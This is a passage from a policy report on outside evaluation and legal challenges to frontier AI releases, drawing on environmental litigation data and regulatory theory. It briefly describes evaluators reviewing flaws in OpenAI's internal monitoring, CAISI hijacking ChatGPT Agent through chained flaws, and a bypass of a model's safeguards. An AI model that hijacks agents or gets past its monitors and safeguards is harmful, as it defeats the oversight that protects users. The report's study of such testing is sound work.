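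Developers have legitimate secrets to protect, since an embedded evaluator could carry valuable ideas to a rival. Two safeguards have been discussed. The first is having employees watch the evaluators at work, but staff may be less frank with an evaluator when a manager is in the room. The second is barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If the second rule covered whole organisations and not just individuals, nobody could make the kind of comparison that METR made between four developers in the spring, and a small evaluator would depend on one company for all its access.

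Access can improve when evaluators complain, as it did for METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach. They had planned to spend two days at the company but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report, and the evaluators edited its structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments. They stood by their findings and said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed.

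They also admitted that they had tried not to discourage developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this had affected what they wrote and redacted. An evaluator can therefore soften a report even when the company has no right to edit it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

On 9 October OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. ITPro later reported that OpenAI had signed agreements with four firms, but researchers complained to NPR that the access fell well short of an employee's.

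### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. The three alleged that OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, according to an NPR report carried by KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

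Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked confidential information, which he denied. He also worried that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. In an open letter, the three asked OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and warned that the firings were making former colleagues afraid to speak.

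OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust beyond what’s outlined in the letter". They said OpenAI had never fired anyone for raising concerns and agreed with much of what the letter asked for.

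The public cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published the results of its investigation. Both accounts could be partly true if the researchers told evaluators something they thought was harmless but OpenAI considered secret. OpenAI did not cut METR off immediately. METR and Redwood published a critical review of OpenAI's internal monitoring on 22 October, though they had done much of that work before the dismissals. Whatever the reason, seeing three colleagues fired in a dispute over sensitive information will probably make employees more careful about what they tell evaluators.

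### What follows from a bad audit under the law

A law could give assessors more influence by attaching a consequence to their findings, as US financial regulation does for company accounts. If an auditor concludes that a listed company's accounts are materially wrong as a whole, the company cannot use them to meet its duty to file audited accounts. Directors cannot simply ignore the auditor, so they negotiate. Existing rules and the main proposals for frontier AI are mostly weaker.

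California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe in their frameworks how they use outside assessors and, when they release a model, to disclose how much those assessors were involved. It does not require developers to hire assessors or publish their conclusions. The attorney general could sue over a serious problem that an assessor found only if the developer had also broken its framework or some other duty in the law.

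An early version of another California bill, SB 813, from 2025, would have authorised private bodies to certify AI models and rewarded developers of certified models with a defence in some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. A developer that lost its certificate would have lost that defence, but could have kept selling the model. The scheme's weakness was that developers would have chosen among certifiers and might have preferred lenient ones.

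The 2025 draft of AB 1405, another California bill, would have set up a state system for AI auditors to enrol and for the public to report their misconduct. This might have helped a developer's critics discredit a careless or biased audit, but the bill would not have required frontier developers to commission audits or act on unfavourable findings.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring outside tests. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that accept its safety chapter must have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, with two main exceptions. A company can skip the test if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the company searches early but cannot find a suitable evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

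Signatories also promise to go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. An evaluator's bad result should count heavily in that decision, but the company makes it. The European Commission's AI Office would see the company's reasoning in a report and could ask questions or open an investigation. If an evaluator objects, the Code does not require the company to delay the release until the Office has done so.

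Independent evaluation is also one of four safety measures in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed on 29 September. The one-page accord is voluntary, though Trump has called it "morally binding". Reuters notes that it does not specify how the reviews should work. A company that released a model despite a damning review could face criticism, but no legal penalty under the accord.

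| Law or proposal | Outside assessment | Automatic consequence of an adverse finding |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Optional, but developers must disclose how far they used it | None |
| SB 813, early version | Optional certification | Loss of a legal defence, if the certifier withdraws its certificate |
| AB 1405, 2025 draft | Optional, with a state system for enrolling auditors | None for the developer |
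| EU Code of Practice | Expected for the riskiest models, with exceptions | None |
| White House Accord | Promised, with no method specified | None |

The FRONTIER Act would go further. If a verifier warned of an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary of commerce would have to consider an order, though not issue one. A stricter law could bar a developer from widening access to a model after an adverse finding until an official had reviewed it. This would give assessors power over the timing of a release, and give developers an even stronger reason to influence who does the assessing.

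### Outside tests that came before a change

Developers have changed systems after outside tests, even when no law required them to. The table lists the best-documented cases and who publicly linked each change to the tests.

| Outside test | What followed | Who disclosed the link |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's test of an early Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Anthropic released a later version | Anthropic, which also said its own staff had seen much the same behaviour |
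| Tests of Anthropic's filters by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (2025) | Anthropic restructured its safeguards | Anthropic |
| CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent (2025) | OpenAI fixed two security flaws | OpenAI and CAISI |
| METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's monitoring (2026) | OpenAI patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards | OpenAI told the evaluators, who had not verified the patches when they published |
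| Another company's discovery of a way round Claude Fable 5's safeguards (2026) | The US government intervened, and Anthropic withdrew the model and added a filter | Press reports and the think tank Third Way |

Only in the last of these cases was a released model taken off the market, and that happened because the company that found the weakness told officials. In the others, the developer repaired or replaced something and kept its product on the market. These fixes are useful, since a repaired filter may prevent real attacks, but they do not show that an assessor could have persuaded the company to accept a narrower release.

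The list is also probably biased, because developers disclosed most of these links themselves. A company has good reason to publicise a flaw it fixed quickly and much less reason to mention advice it rejected. It may also hide an assessor's influence by claiming it had already planned the change. Nobody has published a full record of evaluators' recommendations to a frontier developer and what the company did about each one, so there is no way to tell how often the advice succeeds.

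The clearest evidence comes from ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for a user, because both CAISI and OpenAI described what happened. CAISI found two flaws that OpenAI's engineers at first thought attackers could not exploit because of other protections. CAISI's team then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

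## How much delay and litigation such mechanisms cause

A right to contest a release can burden a developer in several ways that people often group together as delay. The developer may spend months studying its plans before anyone objects. It may then spend years defending a lawsuit, though it can often proceed with its plans during the case. A court or agency may block those plans for some or all of that time. The developer may also drop or change a plan because it fears a lawsuit, an effect that court records don't show.

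These figures can be far apart, as they were for the Smokey Project, a US Forest Service plan to thin and burn about 7,000 acres of Californian forest to reduce wildfire risk. *The Procedural Hangover*, a 2025 report from the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that wants faster permitting, describes the case. The Forest Service finished its environmental review in 2012, and a group called Conservation Congress sued in September 2013. In February 2017 a judge found that the review had not adequately examined the habitat of the northern spotted owl, and barred the work until the Forest Service supplied more information. The judge lifted that order in March 2018, and the group lost its appeal in June 2019. In 2020, before the work had properly begun, a huge wildfire burned the whole site.

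The lawsuit lasted 69 months, but the judge's order covered only about 13. Breakthrough mentions no other order, so the Forest Service may have chosen to wait for much of the remaining time. Breakthrough also concedes that nobody can tell how much the thinning would have affected the fire.

### Time spent on reviews and lawsuits

US agencies' reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) can take years even if nobody sues. *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023) reports that the Department of Energy's full impact statements took 33 months on average between 2003 and 2012 and cost $5.8 million each. Letting outsiders object accounts for only part of that time, because agencies would need some of it anyway.

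The most quoted figure for lawsuits comes from an earlier Breakthrough Institute study, *Understanding NEPA Litigation* (2024), which covers 387 cases that reached federal appeals courts between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won about 80% of them. On average, 4.2 years passed between the publication of the environmental review and the end of the appeal. Breakthrough describes a similar figure for energy projects, 3.9 years, as the delay that litigation caused. But that period begins when the agency publishes its review, before anyone has sued, and includes all the time until the appeal ends, whether or not the project has stopped.

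The sample also makes lawsuits look slower than they are. The legal scholar Eric Biber points out in Legal Planet's *Collecting useful data on NEPA* that cases usually start in a trial court, and many end there. A study of appeals leaves out these cases, including those that settled.

Breakthrough's 2025 report partly fixed this by adding trial courts, which brought the total to more than 1,400 cases. The median project spent one year and seven months in litigation, and 7% spent more than six years. Biber thought this study was better, but *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (Legal Planet, 2025), his article, notes that many suits never produce a decision that appears in the legal database Breakthrough used. Those suits may well end sooner. Still, a study of Forest Service cases summarised by Bennon and Wilson found a similar median of 534 days, and about a year for cases that settled.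 A year and a half is therefore a reasonable estimate for a suit that a judge has to decide.

In 26% of the rulings in the larger Breakthrough study, the court found a legal flaw and ordered the agency to correct it. Breakthrough takes low success rates as a sign that most suits achieve nothing, but Biber replies that they are very weak evidence about the quality of the complaints. If an agency settled every case it expected to lose, it would win nearly every case that reached a judge, even if most of its critics were right.

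### How often critics sue

Estimates of how often critics sue range from one decision in 450 to more than one in four, mostly because researchers compare the number of lawsuits with different sets of decisions. *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2020) compared 1,499 federal court opinions with every decision that agencies made under NEPA, roughly 95% or more of which concern minor actions that need no real study. Adelman and Glicksman, whose work Bennon and Wilson summarise, looked at actions that required a full impact statement. Bennon and Wilson looked only at 355 large transport and energy projects whose final impact statements appeared between 2010 and 2018.

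| Study | Lawsuits compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ruple and Race | All NEPA decisions | 0.2% reached court |
| Ruple and Race | Final impact statements | About 16% led to a court decision |
| Adelman and Glicksman | Actions needing an impact statement | About 20% faced a challenge |
| Bennon and Wilson | Large transport and energy projects | 28% faced a lawsuit |

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours permitting reform, accepts the data behind the low estimates but thinks the data support its position. The bottom row is probably the best guide for frontier AI, because a major release is a large, controversial and expensive decision, more like a pipeline than a routine repair. If a law also covered minor updates, a much smaller share of covered decisions would end up in court.

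In Bennon and Wilson's sample, opponents sued over 64% of solar projects, 38% of wind projects and 26% of new highways. But the average review took 2.4 years for a solar project and 9.6 years for a new highway. Bennon and Wilson suggest that private investors lose money while they wait, so they finish the review quickly and accept the risk of a lawsuit. They think public agencies have less of their own money at stake, so they keep revising their studies to make them harder to challenge. AI developers are private companies in a hurry, so they would presumably behave more like the solar firms.

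By autumn 2022, fewer than half of the 355 projects were operating, and 14% had been cancelled. Lawsuits did not necessarily cause these outcomes, since costs and commodity prices change, and some of the projects needed many years of construction anyway.

Most NEPA suits do not lead to a court order that stops the project. Between 2001 and 2013, federal agencies reported an average of 115 new suits and 32 injunctions a year, or about one injunction for every three or four suits. In the larger Breakthrough study, judges halted work in nearly a quarter of rulings on projects to clear flammable vegetation.

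### Changes made for fear of a suit

The threat of a lawsuit affects many projects that never reach a court. In a 2010 survey that Bennon and Wilson cite, Forest Service officials often ranked the likelihood of litigation above the likely environmental effects when deciding whether a project needed a full impact statement. Courts usually defer to an agency's judgement about the topics it studied but are stricter about topics it left out, so opponents look for something the agency missed and the agency tries to study everything. Regulations from 1978 recommended no more than 150 pages for most impact statements, but between 2013 and 2018 the average was 661 pages, plus 1,042 pages of appendices.

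Fear of a lawsuit can also make a project much more expensive. The planners of Boston's "Big Dig", which put a motorway under the city centre, signed more than 1,500 agreements to reduce or offset its effects, partly to avoid litigation, and these made up half of the total cost. Presumably some of that money paid for things residents needed, and some went to groups that took advantage of the planners' wish to avoid being sued.

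Biber makes the same point about projects in general. The threat of a suit may have improved or worsened many projects that nobody challenged, and a study of lawsuits cannot show which. Such a study would also miss an AI developer that quietly dropped a dangerous feature because its lawyers worried about a suit.

### Delay from nuclear hearings

Delay is even harder to measure in nuclear licensing, because hearings run alongside other work. If the regulator's staff finish their technical review in March and a two-year hearing ends in June, the hearing has delayed the license by only three months. If the reactor is still under construction in June, the hearing may not have delayed its opening at all.

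At the Byron plant in Illinois, the licensing board gave its approval nine months after refusing it, and the company spent part of that time reinspecting its work. Some of the delay therefore produced evidence about the plant's safety, so a simple count of months overstates how much time was wasted. Byron is also only one case, which makes it a poor guide to other plants.

### Court review since Seven County

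In *Seven County*, the Utah railway case, the Supreme Court tried to reduce this kind of litigation by telling judges to defer to agencies' reasonable choices about what to study. Lower courts have taken the instruction seriously. In *One Year After Seven County* (2026), WilmerHale, a law firm that advises companies on permits, reviewed dozens of decisions from the year after the ruling and found that agencies won more than 80% of them.

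That is barely higher than the 80% Breakthrough reported for appeals before the ruling, although the two samples differ. Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, in *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, found a sharper change within a single year. Agencies won outright in 71% of the appeals decided in 2025 and in about 92% of those decided after *Seven County*, which implies that they won fewer than 60% of those decided earlier in the year. But only about a dozen decisions came after the ruling, and the first months of 2025 may have been unusually bad for agencies.

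Judges have also become less willing to cancel an approval when they find a mistake. They often send the study back for correction and let the project continue. The Supreme Court encouraged this in *Seven County*, but the practice had already begun. In 2025, appeals courts considered what to do about a flawed approval in three cases, all decided before that ruling, and left the approval in place each time.

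Critics can still win when an agency has been careless or has defined a project's purpose to rule out alternatives. WilmerHale describes an Alaska case in which the Forest Service built its own growth forecasts into a project's purpose, so that no real alternative could satisfy it. The court found this unlawful. The same argument could help critics challenge an AI developer that defined its product so narrowly that safer versions did not count as alternatives.

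It is too early to know whether *Seven County* has led anyone to build more. In *Seven County's Legacy Still Unwritten A Year Later* (May 2026), Goldberg called the ruling's effect untested because businesses had been cautious.

Congress has since gone further. Down To Earth's *US House passes bill to fast-track energy projects, limit environmental scrutiny* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 the House voted 249–176 for the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which the Senate had already passed, and sent it to President Trump, who had urged Congress to approve it. Legal 500's *Senate Advances Bipartisan Permitting Reform Legislation* (2026) describes the version before the Senate in early November. Under that version, opponents would have 150 days to bring many kinds of challenge, and generally only those who had raised the issue in detailed public comments could sue. Courts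 could rarely cancel an approval or issue an injunction because of a NEPA violation. They would instead send the matter back to the agency with a deadline.

The filing deadline may matter less than it seems, because Breakthrough found that opponents typically sued within six months of the final approval, even though they can now wait up to six years. The limit on injunctions would probably matter far more, because a company would risk less by refusing to settle.

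### What makes a developer settle

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose critics demand a safer design and threaten to sue. A developer that cares only about money will agree if the safer design costs less than it expects to lose by refusing:

cost of the safer design < (chance of losing the case × loss if it loses) + (expected weeks of stay × cost per week)

A stay here means any order that delays the release while the case continues. In this invented example, the safer design costs $20 million, and each week of a stay costs $4 million in lost sales. Losing the case costs only $25 million, because the developer has nearly replaced the model by the time the court rules. Any stay lasts ten weeks. The critics' case is either weak, with a 5% chance of winning, or strong, with a 60% chance.

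| Critics' case | Rule on stays | Expected stay | Expected cost of refusing | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Automatic | 10 weeks | $41.25 million | Agrees |
| Strong | None | 0 weeks | $15 million | Refuses |
| Weak | Only if the judge thinks the case is good | Half a week | $3.25 million | Refuses |
| Strong | Only if the judge thinks the case is good | 6 weeks | $39 million | Agrees |

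The last two rows assume that the chance of a judge granting a stay equals the critics' chance of eventually winning, which is 60% for a strong case. Real judges deciding in a hurry would be less accurate.

With an automatic stay, even a very weak case would give the critics leverage, because five weeks of lost sales would cost the developer as much as the safer design. The developer would agree to almost any demand that cost less than $41 million, even a useless one. Without a stay, the developer would have a financial reason to agree only if the critics had more than an 80% chance of winning.

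The calculation leaves out legal fees and bad publicity, both of which would make the developer more willing to settle. It also assumes that the two sides agree on the odds of winning. If the developer thinks a strong case is weak, it will refuse to settle and the dispute will go to court, which is one reason lawsuits happen.

Anthropic's experience in June 2026 roughly fits the calculation, although the order came from the government rather than a private critic. The company played down the weakness in its safeguards, but with its models off the market, it had a new filter ready within three weeks. Anthropic might have fixed the weakness anyway, but the order gave it a very good reason to do so quickly.

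### Lawsuits and the lifetime of a model

AI development makes final judgments less useful to critics and temporary orders more useful. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, and had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Courts work at very different speeds depending on what somebody asks them to do:

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Emergency order in the ChatGPT stalking case | 4 days after the suit began |
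| Anthropic's models off the market after the June directive | 19 days |
| Longest provisional order under the FRONTIER Act | 45 days |
| Gap between the releases of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra | About 2 months |
| Time to file a challenge under the new permitting bill | 150 days |
| Median time in litigation in the larger Breakthrough study | 19 months |

If a developer released a major model every two months, it would release nine during a lawsuit of median length. By the time a court ruled on the first, few customers would still be using it, which is why the loss from a final defeat is so low in the example above. But frequent releases also make each week off the market more expensive, because a rival may release something better before the stay ends.

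A late ruling may still be valuable if it covers more than one model. A court that decided what a safety framework required for one release would also have decided what it required for the next. US courts can sometimes hear a dispute that has ended if it is likely to recur and would end each time before they could rule. Critics would therefore do better to challenge a practice, such as releasing models without a particular test, than a single model.

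The emergency order in the stalking case took four days because it concerned one man's account, which OpenAI had already suspended. A preliminary injunction against a whole release would take longer, since both sides would need to submit evidence and probably expert testimony. Even if the ruling took only two months, the developer might by then have launched the model and begun replacing it. Critics who learn of a release on the day it happens would rarely get an order in time to affect it.

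Officials can act faster. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the June directive, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites. But a company can hardly present its side in that time, and it may also sue if it thinks an order is wrong.

### Lawsuits by industry

Companies have long used the courts to fight safety measures. In *Hornbeck v. Salazar*, firms that supplied ships and services to offshore rigs challenged the Deepwater Horizon drilling moratorium. A judge blocked the moratorium about two weeks after they sued, and the government replaced it about three weeks later. The ruling led to little drilling and set the government back only briefly, but both sides still had to pay for the litigation.

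Companies also use laws that people associate with environmental groups. Breakthrough found that a quarter of the judgments it studied involved no nonprofit organisations. In one of the 2025 appeals, Badger Helicopters argued unsuccessfully that the federal government had considered too few alternatives in its plans for flights. An AI developer could likewise challenge an official restriction on its model by arguing that officials had breached a duty to consider alternatives. A rival could use the same duty to hold up a competitor's launch, and would profit from every week of delay even if its case was hopeless.

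### Ways to limit delay

Legislators have several ways to limit these costs, though most of them also take something away from critics with good cases.

Deadlines are the most popular way to reduce delay. NEPA has had a two-year limit for full impact statements since 2023, and the new permitting bill would add more deadlines. But deadlines may lead to more lawsuits. Ruple and Race found that agencies that spent longer on their reviews faced fewer challenges, and warned that rushing could cause delay later. This doesn't prove that slow reviews prevent lawsuits, since the agencies also handle different kinds of projects. Bennon and Wilson found the same pattern when they compared solar farms with highways, but they attribute it to who paid for the projects.

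Deadlines also need consequences for missing them. The old page limits had little effect because an agency risked more by leaving something out than by exceeding the limit. A useful deadline for AI would have to be days or weeks long and apply to the developer's disclosures as well as the critics' objections. A 150-day filing period suits a pipeline that will operate for decades, but it would often be longer than the time an AI model remains its company's best product.

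In the example above, a merits threshold for stays, which requires critics to show early that they will probably win, best separates strong cases from weak ones. But in practice the developer holds most of the evidence, so a critic with a strong case may look weak in the first week. The threshold would work much better if the developer had to hand over its test results at the same time.

Technical experts could help a judge apply such a threshold. Nuclear licensing boards usually include two, and since 1989 they have admitted only objections supported by some evidence. A similar panel for AI might take ten days to decide whether an objection was serious enough to justify a stay. The panel would probably reject the most speculative claims, but critics of a secret model would find it as hard to convince as a judge.

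The new permitting bill would allow opponents to sue only if they had commented first. This discourages them from saving an objection for court and gives the agency a chance to fix the problem before anyone sues. The requirement is fair only if people can see the plan while there is still time to comment. An AI law that copied it without requiring developers to publish their plans would prevent almost everyone from suing.

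In the United States, each side normally pays its own legal costs, whoever wins. If the loser had to pay both sides' costs, weak cases would become more expensive to bring and strong ones cheaper. For example, if each side spent $500,000, critics with a 5% chance of winning would expect to pay $950,000 instead of $500,000, while those with a 60% chance would expect to pay $400,000. But a small charity might not be able to risk a $1 million bill even when the odds favoured it, whereas a frontier developer would hardly notice one. Many citizen-suit laws avoid this problem by making only defendants pay the other side's costs when they lose, but this does less to discourage weak claims.

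Approval by default would limit delay most reliably. Under OpenAI's plan for federal testing, for example, a developer could release its model if the evaluation missed its deadline. But the developer could then gain from a slow evaluation, and it could cause one by submitting thousands of pages in the last week or several models at once. Legislators could reduce this risk by starting the clock only when an official confirms that the application is complete. The original text of the permitting bill would give agencies 60 days to decide whether an application is complete, according to National Law Review's *Senate Permitting Bill Would Reshape Environmental Permitting And Reviews* (2026).

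A narrower stay might work better than any of these. In the dispute over vetted users, a law could let the developer release the model to them at once but make it delay general access until somebody had examined the objection. If this reduced the cost of a stay from $4 million a week to $1 million, an automatic ten-week stay would cost $10 million. The developer would expect to lose $11.25 million by fighting the weak case and $25 million by fighting the strong one. Because the safer design costs $20 million, the developer would refuse the weak demand and agree to the strong one, without a judge having to guess in advance who was right.

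These results depend on the invented numbers. With a stay of 20 weeks, for example, the developer would give in to both demands. A legislator would need to know roughly how much a week of restricted access costs a developer, and the developer would have a strong incentive to exaggerate it.

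## Arguments for and against giving outsiders this power

A narrower stay would reduce the burden of outside challenges on developers, but some critics of AI regulation think outsiders should have no binding power. The two sides disagree about facts, such as how often officials give in to industry, and about who should decide which risks the public runs.

### The argument for binding power

Supporters can make their case in five steps:

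1. A developer bears only part of the harm its systems may do, so it will accept more risk than the public would.
2. Competition punishes caution. A company that waits while its rivals carry on loses ground, and nobody is much safer.
3. Officials may fail to correct this, because the industry has captured them or because they have too few staff.
4. Outsiders with the officials' information and a right to act on it can put pressure on both the developer and the officials.
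5. Some outsiders should therefore have that right.

Even opponents accept much of the first step. Ball, who opposes most lawsuits over misuse, describes a hypothetical in which AI agents commit 10,000 frauds in a day, the police pursue each case, and the developer owes nothing. He thinks any sound system must make developers bear a meaningful share of the costs of such misuse. On competition, Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that each company can slow only its own work.

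The best-known argument for the third and fourth steps comes from Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*. They start from a model of pollution control by the political scientist John Scholz, in which a firm and a regulator each choose whether to cooperate:

| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator enforces every rule |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tries to meet the law's aims | 100 tons removed, firm pays $2 million | 125 tons removed, firm pays $4 million |
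| Firm evades the law | 50 tons removed, firm pays $1 million | 75 tons removed, firm pays $3 million |

If the firm and the regulator meet only once, the firm saves $1 million by evading and the regulator removes 25 more tons by being strict, whatever the other does. They end up with 75 tons removed and a $3 million bill, although both would prefer 100 tons and $2 million. If they meet repeatedly, each can punish the other for cheating, which makes cooperation possible.

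Capture happens when the regulator starts to care about the firm's interests as well as the public's. Strict enforcement against an evading firm would remove another 25 tons of pollution but cost the firm another $2 million, and a captured regulator may decide not to enforce the rules strictly. Ayres and Braithwaite think a little of this sympathy is useful because it also discourages a regulator from demanding expensive equipment from a firm that has already cut its pollution more cheaply, but too much of it lets firms break the law.

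The same conditions encourage both cooperation and capture. A study of 96 Australian regulators found that they prosecuted less when they supervised a few firms in one industry, sent the same inspectors each time and hired many inspectors from that industry. Frontier AI has few companies and a small pool of experts, many of whom have worked for a developer or will. Rotating inspectors and limiting their discretion would reduce capture but also make cooperation harder.

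Ayres and Braithwaite's solution is "tripartism", which adds a public interest group as a third party. The group gets all the information the regulator has, takes part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and has the same power as the regulator to sue or prosecute. In a factory, for example, an elected union safety representative would accompany the inspector, receive the inspector's report, and be able to take the company to court if the inspector wrongly declined to. By 1992 most Australian states had moved in this direction. Their earlier article, *Tripartism* (1991), called the case for it "purely theoretical" and asked others to find out where tripartism works.

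### The argument against it

The opposing case also has five steps:

1. Outsiders rarely know enough about a system to judge how its developer should design it.
2. They answer to no electorate.
3. Procedures for challenging a decision favour whoever gains from delay.
4. Delay withholds useful technology from the public and helps less careful rivals.
5. Decisions should therefore stay with developers or with officials whom voters can hold to account.

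US agencies have to consult the public, study alternatives and defend their decisions in court. In *The Procedure Fetish*, the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley (2019) argues that no level of procedure is neutral, though lawyers usually describe these requirements as neutral safeguards. Stricter court review favors people with the most to lose from government action over those who stand to gain. He points out that Republicans in Congress proposed extra procedures because they wanted fewer regulations.

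Bagley also doubts that procedure makes agencies legitimate. The Federal Reserve sets its main interest rate without inviting public comment, yet 63% of Americans viewed it favourably in a 2018 poll and 19% unfavourably. He admits that popularity is not the same as legitimacy. According to an essay from the Niskanen Center, "abundance liberals" such as Ezra Klein and Jen Pahlka have since taken up his argument, and more liberals are reconsidering lawsuits as a way to hold powerful interests to account.

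Ball has a similar worry about AI. He expects advanced AI to threaten the incomes of lawyers, teachers, doctors, media companies and financial firms, which are among the strongest lobbies in American politics. A central regulator would give all of them one place to press for restrictions. They might ask, for example, that a licensed professional check any AI output that competes with the profession's work. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly. He is criticizing a government regulator, but a broad private right to sue would make it even easier for the same groups to seek restrictions.

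### Whether officials need outsiders

Competition between companies is not enough to justify giving outsiders binding power. If competition keeps any one company from being careful on its own, the obvious remedy is a rule that binds all of them, which officials could enforce. Outsiders need a right of their own only if officials would fail to act, so the case for binding power depends heavily on the claim about regulatory capture and staffing.

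That claim is hard to test. Baxter, who writes about bank regulation, calls capture "a very unsteady concept" because it is very hard, and perhaps sometimes impossible, to tell who can capture whom. When a regulator accepts a company's argument, the company may have used improper influence or may have been right. Bagley argues that agencies' bad decisions more often come from poor leadership, untrained staff or too little money than from missing procedures. If so, increasing CAISI's budget might do more good than giving campaign groups a right to sue.

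But legislators may not provide the money. Ball cites the federal bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips, which has long lacked adequate funding and modern computers even though both parties support its work. He concludes that private bodies should do more of the checking. Officials who depend on companies can also be captured by them, even when nobody behaves corruptly. The Roosevelt Institute's *Rethinking Regulation* (2016) warns that officials who rely on an industry for data and cooperation become easier for it to influence. Officials who assess an unreleased model rely on its developer for nearly everything.

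Even if officials fail, outsiders may not correct them. *Self-interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of Ayres and Braithwaite, argues that they underestimate the influence of interest groups, and that empowering such groups is therefore unlikely to serve the general welfare. *Empowering Stakeholders* finds that such schemes work only when the issue is local, the groups are willing to cooperate, and mainstream groups can exclude fringe ones. The release of a frontier model is not a local issue, and some critics want no release at all, so they may be unwilling to cooperate. Excluding them would make negotiation easier but give them good reason to call the process rigged.

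These conditions apply mainly to joint negotiation. A group does not need a good relationship with a developer to read its test results or sue it, so those two parts of tripartism look more promising for frontier AI than negotiation does.

### Whether outsiders know enough

Outsiders can find flaws a developer missed, as CAISI did with ChatGPT Agent, but judging a whole design is harder. An evaluator may prove that a filter fails without knowing whether a stronger one would block thousands of legitimate requests, or how much it would cost to run. The independent monitor of Upstart's lending model could compare designs, but only because it had its own technical team and access to the model.

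Information alone may not be enough either. Murphy (2014) thinks nothing can realistically remove the imbalance of resources between public interest groups and industry, though earlier access to information would help. He cites the legal scholar Wendy Wagner, who argues that reforms meant to open up rulemaking let regulated companies overwhelm agencies with information. A developer could overwhelm a charity in the same way by handing over 50,000 pages of test logs. Ayres and Braithwaite anticipated part of this problem. They wrote that tripartism will not work if the weaker party has no power and no source of information, and wanted the state to pay for technical advisers.

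Independent experts are also hard to hire, because people who understand frontier models well enough to challenge a developer have often worked for one or hope to. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that this limits how independent any supervisor can be. A long ban on moving between developers and supervisors would reduce the conflict of interest, but fewer experts would apply. So opponents are right that most outsiders could not judge a design today, but that is a better reason to restrict this power to qualified, funded bodies than to refuse it to everyone.

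### Whom the outsiders answer to

A campaign group that blocks a release may impose its own view of acceptable risk on millions of people who never chose it. Adding more groups does not necessarily make the process more democratic. Seifter (2016) points out that interest groups dominate procedures meant for public participation and have access that most individuals lack.

Supporters can reply that nobody elected the developers either. This is a good answer to the claim that companies should keep the decision. It works poorly against Bagley, who would leave the decision to officials, because voters can at least remove the politicians who appoint those officials.

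Ayres and Braithwaite want groups to compete for the regulator's third seat, so that a group could lose its place if it neglected the public. Political parties could say in their election platforms which groups they would choose, or every citizen could get a voucher to give to a group, and the group with the most vouchers would get the seat. A group may not have to take a seat to have influence. In the early 1980s the Australian Federation of Consumer Organizations sat on only about 50 standards committees at a time, because it could not afford more. Sometimes it declined a seat but asked for the minutes, so the committee knew it could still step in.

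They also limit tripartism to enforcing existing laws. The legislature decides how much risk to allow, and the outsider only makes sure that somebody enforces the decision. This would answer most of the objection if an AI law were specific, for example if it forbade a release when a filter fails more than once in 1,000 attempts at a specified test. But if the law only required "adequate safeguards", whoever sued would be asking a judge to settle a political question, so the case for letting private groups enforce it would be weaker.

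### Who gains from procedure and delay

Bagley is writing about limits on government, so his argument does not simply count against critics of AI companies. When officials want to restrict a model, the developer has the most to lose, and it benefits from every hearing and appeal they must go through. For example, the FRONTIER Act's emergency procedure gives only developers a right to a hearing. A follower of Bagley might well support a strong regulator that could act quickly while opposing extensive procedural rights for anyone.

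In a private challenge to a developer's own decision, delay helps people who oppose the release, some of whom want to prevent harm and others to protect their business. The figures from environmental law suggest that delay can be a serious burden, but they do not measure how often a challenge improved a project.

Delay also does less harm in some cases than opponents suggest. If a court suspends a release, the developer loses sales but can usually keep doing research, so its technical lead may not shrink much. An order to stop training would shrink it more. Foreign competitors are a harder problem, because an American right to sue would not slow a company in China. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down. They answer that rivals have accepted checks before, when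 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors visit missile sites. But those inspections were based on a treaty, and a court order against one company would not make its rivals negotiate.

### A critic who is right but cannot prove it in time

Suppose an evaluator has five days to test a model and sees it break into a copy of a hospital's network once. The evaluator is right about the danger but needs three more weeks to repeat the result, and the launch comes before then. A judge who required proof would let the release go ahead.

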